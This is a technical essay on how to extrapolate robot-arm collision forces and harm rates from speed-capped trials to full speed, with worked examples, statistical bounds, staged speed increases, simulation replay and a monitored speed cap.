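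They also cite Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but called much larger ones "figments of the imagination". Going from 0.25 to 1 m/s multiplies a robot's speed by 4, which is below 10, but it multiplies the energy by 16 and, in the earlier estimate for a blow to a free hand, the share of people who feel pain by more than 50.

### A worked example

Suppose a team runs 1,000 trials of a learned policy at up to 0.25 m/s, next to an instrumented dummy that stands in for a person. The dummy's chest can swing back when hit, except where there is a wall behind it. The robot touches the chest in 20 trials. Three of these contacts exceed 70 N, and none exceeds 280 N, the limit for a free impact on the chest. The team wants to run the robot at 1 m/s and counts any contact over the limit as harmful.

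Under the contact formula, a 70 N blow at 0.25 m/s becomes a 280 N blow at 1 m/s. If everything else stays the same, the three hardest contacts become harmful, which gives 3 per 1,000 trials. More generally,

full-speed harm rate = *g* × (capped rate of contacts above limit ÷ *r*) + *N*

Here *r* is the factor by which force grows, and *g* is the factor by which contacts become more frequent. *N* is the harm from failure modes that don't occur under the cap. The first estimate sets *r* to 4, *g* to 1 and *N* to zero.

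Contact frequency will probably change. If failures become 1.5 times as common and each is twice as likely to reach the dummy because the arm overshoots farther, *g* is 3 and the estimate rises to 9 per 1,000.

Suppose the hardest contact was the 203 N clamping case from the earlier table, with the arm moving at 0.05 m/s and its motors pushing with 100 N. At four times the speed, the formula for a trapped chest gives only 241 N, which is still under 280 N, whereas multiplying the measured force by four gives 812 N. The remaining force stays at 100 N, below the clamping limit of 140 N.

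However, if the team also doubles the motor force when it lifts the speed cap, the remaining force becomes 200 N and exceeds the clamping limit at any speed.

The factor of 4 for free impacts is also uncertain. In the earlier example of a chest that stiffens as it compresses, quadrupling the speed multiplied the force by seven. With that factor, any free impact measured above 40 N under the caps would be harmful at full speed. If seven of the 20 contacts were free impacts above 40 N, including the two above 70 N, the number of harmful free impacts would rise from two to seven.

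| Assumptions about full speed | Harmful contacts per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Force × 4, same number of contacts | 3 |
| Force × 4, three times as many contacts | 9 |
| As above, but the clamping contact stays within its limits | 6 |
| As above, but force × 7 for free impacts | 21 |
| Any of these, plus a new failure mode | Higher by an unknown amount |

Estimates from the same log range from 3 to 21 harmful contacts, excluding new failure modes. Chance also adds uncertainty, because three harmful contacts in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 to 8.7 per 1,000 (95% interval).

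The last row could matter most. If the gripper throws a part in one of every 100 full-speed trials, and one thrown part in five hits someone hard enough to do harm, thrown parts add 2 harms per 1,000 trials. If it throws a part in one of every 10 trials, they add 20. If the robot never threw anything at 0.25 m/s, the capped log would be the same in both cases.

### What zero harmful contacts in 1,000 trials can show

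None of the 1,000 capped trials had a harmful contact, so the team can put an upper bound on the harm rate. If the true chance of a harmful contact is *p* per trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.3%, or 3 per 1,000, which matches the first estimate in the table only by coincidence. The bound applies only to trials at 0.25 m/s and would still hold if the robot harmed someone in half of the trials at 1 m/s.

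Most robot studies have far fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that evaluations of robot arms often have only 10 to 60. If no harmful contacts occur, the upper bound on the harm rate is 26% after 10 trials and 4.9% after 60. Showing that a robot harms someone in fewer than one in 10,000 trials would take about 30,000 trials without a harmful contact.

The bound also requires the trials to be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot ran continuously. Suppose the team ran 20 trials in each of 50 arrangements of the cell. If the arrangement alone determines whether the robot does harm, the team has only 50 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 5.8%.

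Missed contacts weaken the bound on the harm rate further. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If the dummy's sensors detect only half of all harmful contacts, the bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

*CORE-RL* (2026) tests a policy under stated levels of noise, counts the failures, and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate for those noise levels. The policy qualifies for use only if this bound is below a chosen threshold. Because such a bound depends on the test conditions, a bound from a capped trial should likewise be reported with the trial's speed and force limits.

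*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) says that the usual statistical methods treat earlier results as invalid after any change in a system or its use. The paper presents a method for carrying more of that evidence over when a change probably makes the system safer, such as adding an independent safety monitor. With the monitor, the system should fail dangerously only in some of the situations in which it would have failed before.

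Safety evidence can count for much less after conditions change, even if the new conditions are probably no more dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Before counting any test results, the assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving scenarios. The assessor wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 in summer. For this purpose, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. The calculation is deliberately cautious, so a less cautious method might give the winter evidence more weight.

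Few engineers could be 90% confident that a robot is no more dangerous at four times the capped speed, so this method gives them little reason to count capped trials towards a bound on the full-speed harm rate. They could more easily justify using full-speed results to support slower operation.

### The assumptions behind scaling

Multiplying a harm rate measured under caps by known factors gives the correct rate at full speed if the same failure modes occur at both speeds and we know how speed affects the frequency of each mode, the chance that a failure reaches a person, and the contact force. The calculation must also account for any other change in the robot or its surroundings.

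The force law has the best support, and a team can check it by driving the robot into a measuring device at several speeds. In the Munich collision tests, the peak force on the forehead setting rose somewhat more than in proportion to speed. If that trend continued, quadrupling the speed would multiply the force by about 5 instead of 4, and the threshold in the example would fall from 70 N to 56 N. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how often contacts occur, and it applies only to free impacts with the same posture and payload.

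People make the number of contacts hard to predict. The ninefold rise in late reactions estimated earlier could alone make *g* about 9, three times the value in the example. A dummy never presses a stop button or steps aside, so trials with dummies can't measure this effect. Experiments on people's reactions can measure it if a barrier protects the people or the robot is virtual. The team also has to observe the workplace to estimate exposure.

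The failure rate doesn't always rise with speed, as the half-speed failures in ParcelStow showed. *FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested learned policies at several speeds on ten simulated tasks, with 50 runs per task at each speed. Simple resampling merges planned movements to speed up the robot and splits them into smaller ones to slow it down. The FreeSpeed method changes the pace most where the planned path is straight. It stays closer to the original movements where the path turns, which often means the robot is grasping or placing something.

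| Commanded speed | Success, simple resampling | Actual speed, simple resampling | Success, FreeSpeed | Actual speed, FreeSpeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 × normal | 74% | 0.33 × | 90% | 0.40 × |
| 0.5 × normal | 84% | 0.57 × | 90% | 0.63 × |
| Normal | 89% | 1 × | 89% | 1 × |
| 1.5 × normal | 80% | 1.28 × | 90% | 1.22 × |
| 2 × normal | 61% | 1.48 × | 89% | 1.35 × |

With simple resampling, the policies failed 26% of the time at the slowest setting and 11% at normal speed. The direction of the effect varied by task. On one task, the failure rate rose from 20% at normal speed to 62% at the slowest setting, while on another it fell from 36% at normal speed to 18% at half speed. Hu and colleagues think slowing down, like speeding up, can give a policy inputs unlike its training data.

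FreeSpeed kept the average success rate almost constant, partly by following speed commands less closely. A team could use a method like this to make a slow trial more representative of the policy's normal behaviour, but any calculation would have to use the actual speeds rather than the commanded ones. The success rates don't show whether the remaining failures became more dangerous.

The weakest assumption is that the failure modes stay the same at full speed, since a team can't test it under the cap. A policy that looks reliable can deteriorate sharply with a modest increase in speed, as Enwerem and colleagues found in ParcelStow. Engineers can get a warning from measurements such as the parcel's growing tilt, but only if they already know what to measure. They can also use physics to list possible new failure modes, such as objects slipping out of the gripper once acceleration exceeds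 what friction can hold. The team can then look for these at higher speeds, but can't be sure the list is complete.

Teams often break the last assumption between the trial and deployment, for example by retraining the policy, fitting a stronger gripper, or loosening the force limit along with the speed cap. To attribute any difference in harm to speed, they would have to keep the software and hardware the same and change only the speed.

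On this evidence, an engineer can reasonably scale the force of a free impact to a speed a few times higher, especially after checking some speeds in between. Scaling a whole harm rate isn't reasonable, because the number of contacts and the new failure modes depend on things the capped trial didn't measure.

### Raising the speed in steps

The team in the example could go from 0.25 to 1 m/s in steps, testing at 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 m/s. Each step roughly doubles the energy but raises the force of a free impact by only about 40%. Before each step, the team would use the earlier results to predict the number of contacts and their forces, then compare the prediction with what happens. This tests the scaling assumptions over small increases in speed.

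The team should write down the stopping rule before the first step. It might stop if a new failure mode appears or if there are many more contacts than predicted. It might also stop if a free impact exceeds about 195 N, because the same impact at the next speed would exceed 280 N. With a single jump to 1 m/s, that threshold would be 70 N. Clamping contacts need a separate rule based on the force that remains after the impact.

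Each step also needs enough trials to reveal new failures. A failure mode that occurs in 1% of trials has a 5% chance of going unseen in 300 trials, so four steps would take about 1,200 trials. For a mode that occurs once in 1,000 trials, the same reliability would take about 12,000 trials across the four steps.

Aircraft engineers have used a similar approach to test for flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy an aircraft. They raise the airspeed in steps, disturb the aircraft at each one and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* describes one case in which engineers predicted flutter by extrapolating from lower speeds, and another in which no valid extrapolation was possible. They had adopted the method as routine after an aircraft developed flutter at a lower speed than it had already flown. An aircraft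 that has flown safely at one speed may therefore still flutter at that speed, or a lower one, on a later flight. A robot could likewise become unsafe at a speed it had already passed, or a lower one, if its payload changed or its gripper wore.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) present a formal method for expanding operation in stages in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They calculate how much more a system can operate after a period without accidents while keeping the chance of any accident below a chosen level. The answer depends on the probability the assessor assigned, before operation began, to the system having no dangerous fault.

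| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further trials supported by 1,000 accident-free trials |
|---|---|
| 50% | 200 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |

These figures are for 95% confidence that the further trials will also be accident-free. They apply only if past and future trials have the same mix of conditions, which Bishop and colleagues say includes velocity. Their method was designed for increasing the number of vehicles and can't by itself justify running a robot faster. A team that raises the speed has to start a new count of trials at each increase.

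The count also restarts after an accident, because a single accident destroys the confidence the method had built up. Retraining the policy to fix the cause doesn't restore that confidence, since the new policy may have new faults. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system could make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

Extending the trend in harm rates from the first few speeds to the next could help decide how many trials to run at 0.7 m/s, but the decision to let people near the robot at that speed should wait for the results of those trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines the similar practice of extrapolating how often human drivers have to take over from self-driving cars, and concludes that such trends are valuable for planning but shouldn't be the direct basis for safety decisions.

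Teams also have to decide in advance when they will look at the data. If they check an ordinary 95% bound after every trial and stop when the result is favorable, they will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that allows early stopping without raising the error rate this way, and needs up to 32% fewer trials. The test is for comparing two policies, not for deciding whether a speed is safe, but a rule for when to stop trials at each speed step needs the same kind of correction.

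### Full-speed runs in an empty cell

A robot can run at full speed before anyone knows whether it is safe for people, as long as only dummies and measuring devices are within its reach. The team in the example could repeat its 1,000 trials at 1 m/s with the same dummy. If no contact exceeded 280 N, the bound of 3 per 1,000 would apply at full speed, without scaling, to a motionless person in the dummy's position. If 9 contacts exceeded 280 N, the team would have measured the full-speed rate directly.

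Deliberately driving the arm into a dummy shows how hard the robot hits, while running the policy near the dummy can show how often it causes such an impact. Deliberate impacts are still useful because a team can test many postures and body parts, as well as clamping against a wall, in an afternoon instead of waiting for rare accidents.

In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) report driving a robot that collects litter in parks into four measuring devices covering a range of stiffnesses. The test speed, 0.3 m/s, was also the robot's target speed in autonomous mode, so these tests needed little or no extrapolation. But the robot moved faster under remote control and exceeded the acceptable impact force, a hazard that testing only the autonomous mode would have missed.

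A team can also use surrogates to test whether a robot detects people in time. Memmesheimer and colleagues built cylindrical shapes to represent a five-year-old standing or squatting, along with a hiking pole and the thin chrome leg of a barbecue. The robot's camera detected the objects in most tests but missed the barbecue leg in at least one. A team could repeat these tests at each speed step, because a faster robot travels farther during the same detection delay. The learned policy may still behave differently around a dummy than around a person who moves and wears ordinary clothes.

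Measuring fast impacts also requires suitable instruments. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) reports an average of 50.5 N over eight impacts near the arm's top speed, measured with a push-pull gauge. It compares this with a calculated 575 N for a human palm strike at a similar speed, using an effective mass of 1.39 kg and an impact lasting 13 milliseconds. Those numbers imply a speed of about 5.4 m/s. At that speed, a 50.5 N force lasting 13 milliseconds would stop only about 0.12 kg, which seems too little for a robot arm. The impact may have lasted much longer than the palm strike, or the gauge may have missed a short peak. Readers can't tell which without a record of force over time, so the low reading is weak evidence that the arm is safe at full speed.

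With nobody in the cell, the team could test slightly above the intended speed, for example at 1.2 m/s for a robot that will work at 1 m/s. The extrapolation would then run from high stress to low, as in accelerated life testing. The faster runs might produce failures that would never occur in use, so the team would have to find the cause of each one. Escobar and Meeker mention a case of engineers making a costly effort to remove a failure mode that only the excessive test stress had caused.

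Broken equipment is the main practical obstacle. A policy that fails often at full speed may wreck grippers and dummies long before it completes 1,000 trials. Raising the speed in steps also helps with this, because the team can fix the common failures at lower speeds. Full-speed runs with dummies can't show how people would react, so estimating a harm rate for a real workplace also requires data on exposure and human behaviour.

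### Replaying capped failures in simulation

A simulator can also show what might have happened if a capped failure had occurred at full speed. Engineers recreate the positions of the robot, the object and the dummy shortly before the failure, then run the simulation without the cap. They can repeat this hundreds of times with different friction and starting positions.

In the example, the team would replay all 20 contacts in the simulator at 1 m/s. They would use the simulated forces instead of assuming that every force is four times as high. Clamping would need no special correction as long as the simulator modelled the motors and the wall. The team could also raise the speed and force limits separately to see which affects each contact more.

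The policy has to run inside the simulation. If engineers only replay its recorded commands faster, they don't test how it would respond to the different camera images and delays at full speed.

Replaying only the failures leaves out the trials most likely to reveal new ones. The other 980 trials ended without contact at 0.25 m/s, but some might have ended in contact at 1 m/s, for example if the object flew out of the gripper. The team should also replay a large random sample of those trials, or all of them if it has enough computing power.

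The results depend on how well the simulator reproduces real contacts. *Beyond Binary Success* notes that the gap between simulation and reality makes rigorous comparisons of policies difficult, and the LABIT assembly benchmark found that simulated forces differed from real ones in size and duration. A sensible first check is to replay the 20 contacts at their original speed. If the simulator gives 120 N for a blow measured at 80 N, the team has a reason to distrust it at 1 m/s. A good match at low speed doesn't show that the simulator is accurate at 1 m/s, because it may model slow contact well but leave out the way tissue stiffens under a harder blow.

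A few real impacts at intermediate and full speed can provide a better check. Some recent statistical methods combine a few hardware trials with many simulated ones, which can reduce the number of real runs needed but not eliminate them. These methods work only for hazards the simulator can represent. For example, a simulator that doesn't model cables will never show a robot failing because it caught one.

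### Keeping the cap in deployment

A team can avoid extrapolating in speed by deploying the robot at the trials' speed cap of 0.25 m/s. The harm rate from the trials then applies directly, provided that the people, tasks and equipment are also the same. That rate already includes any harm in the trials from dropped objects and clamping, which a speed cap does little to make safer.

Lowering a robot's speed doesn't always lengthen the job in proportion, because gripping and waiting may take as long as before. Policies can also work slowly without failing more often. On four real tasks, Hu and colleagues' method ran policies at actual speeds from 0.38 to 1.97 times normal, and they succeeded 94.0% of the time on average, compared with 93.8% for the unmodified policies.

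The cap has to hold in every mode in which the robot might meet a person. The park-cleaning robot can exceed the cap in its faster remote-control mode, and the accident records include machines that returned to normal operation while someone was still doing maintenance. A software limit can also fail, so the team has to include the chance of failure in its harm rate or use an arm that physically can't go faster.

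Some robots keep the cap only when people are near, like the arms in the motor factory that slowed down when something came close to the worktable. This recovers much of the lost productivity, but the harm rate then depends on how often the monitor misses someone. If *m* is the share of approaches it misses,

harm rate = (1 − *m*) × capped rate + *m* × full-speed rate

Suppose each trial involves one approach and the monitor misses one approach in 100. If the full-speed rate is 9 harmful contacts per 1,000 trials, missed approaches add 0.09 harmful contacts per 1,000 trials. If the true full-speed rate were ten times as high, they would add 0.9. A team that keeps the cap near people can therefore tolerate a very rough estimate of the full-speed rate.

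This works only if the team tests the monitor under realistic conditions. The team can move dummies towards the robot while it runs at full speed in an otherwise empty cell, and about 300 approaches without a miss would put *m* below 1% with 95% confidence. A detection should count as a miss if the robot doesn't slow to the capped speed before reaching the dummy. The test should vary the clothing, lighting and direction of approach, because the bound applies only to the kinds of approach tested.
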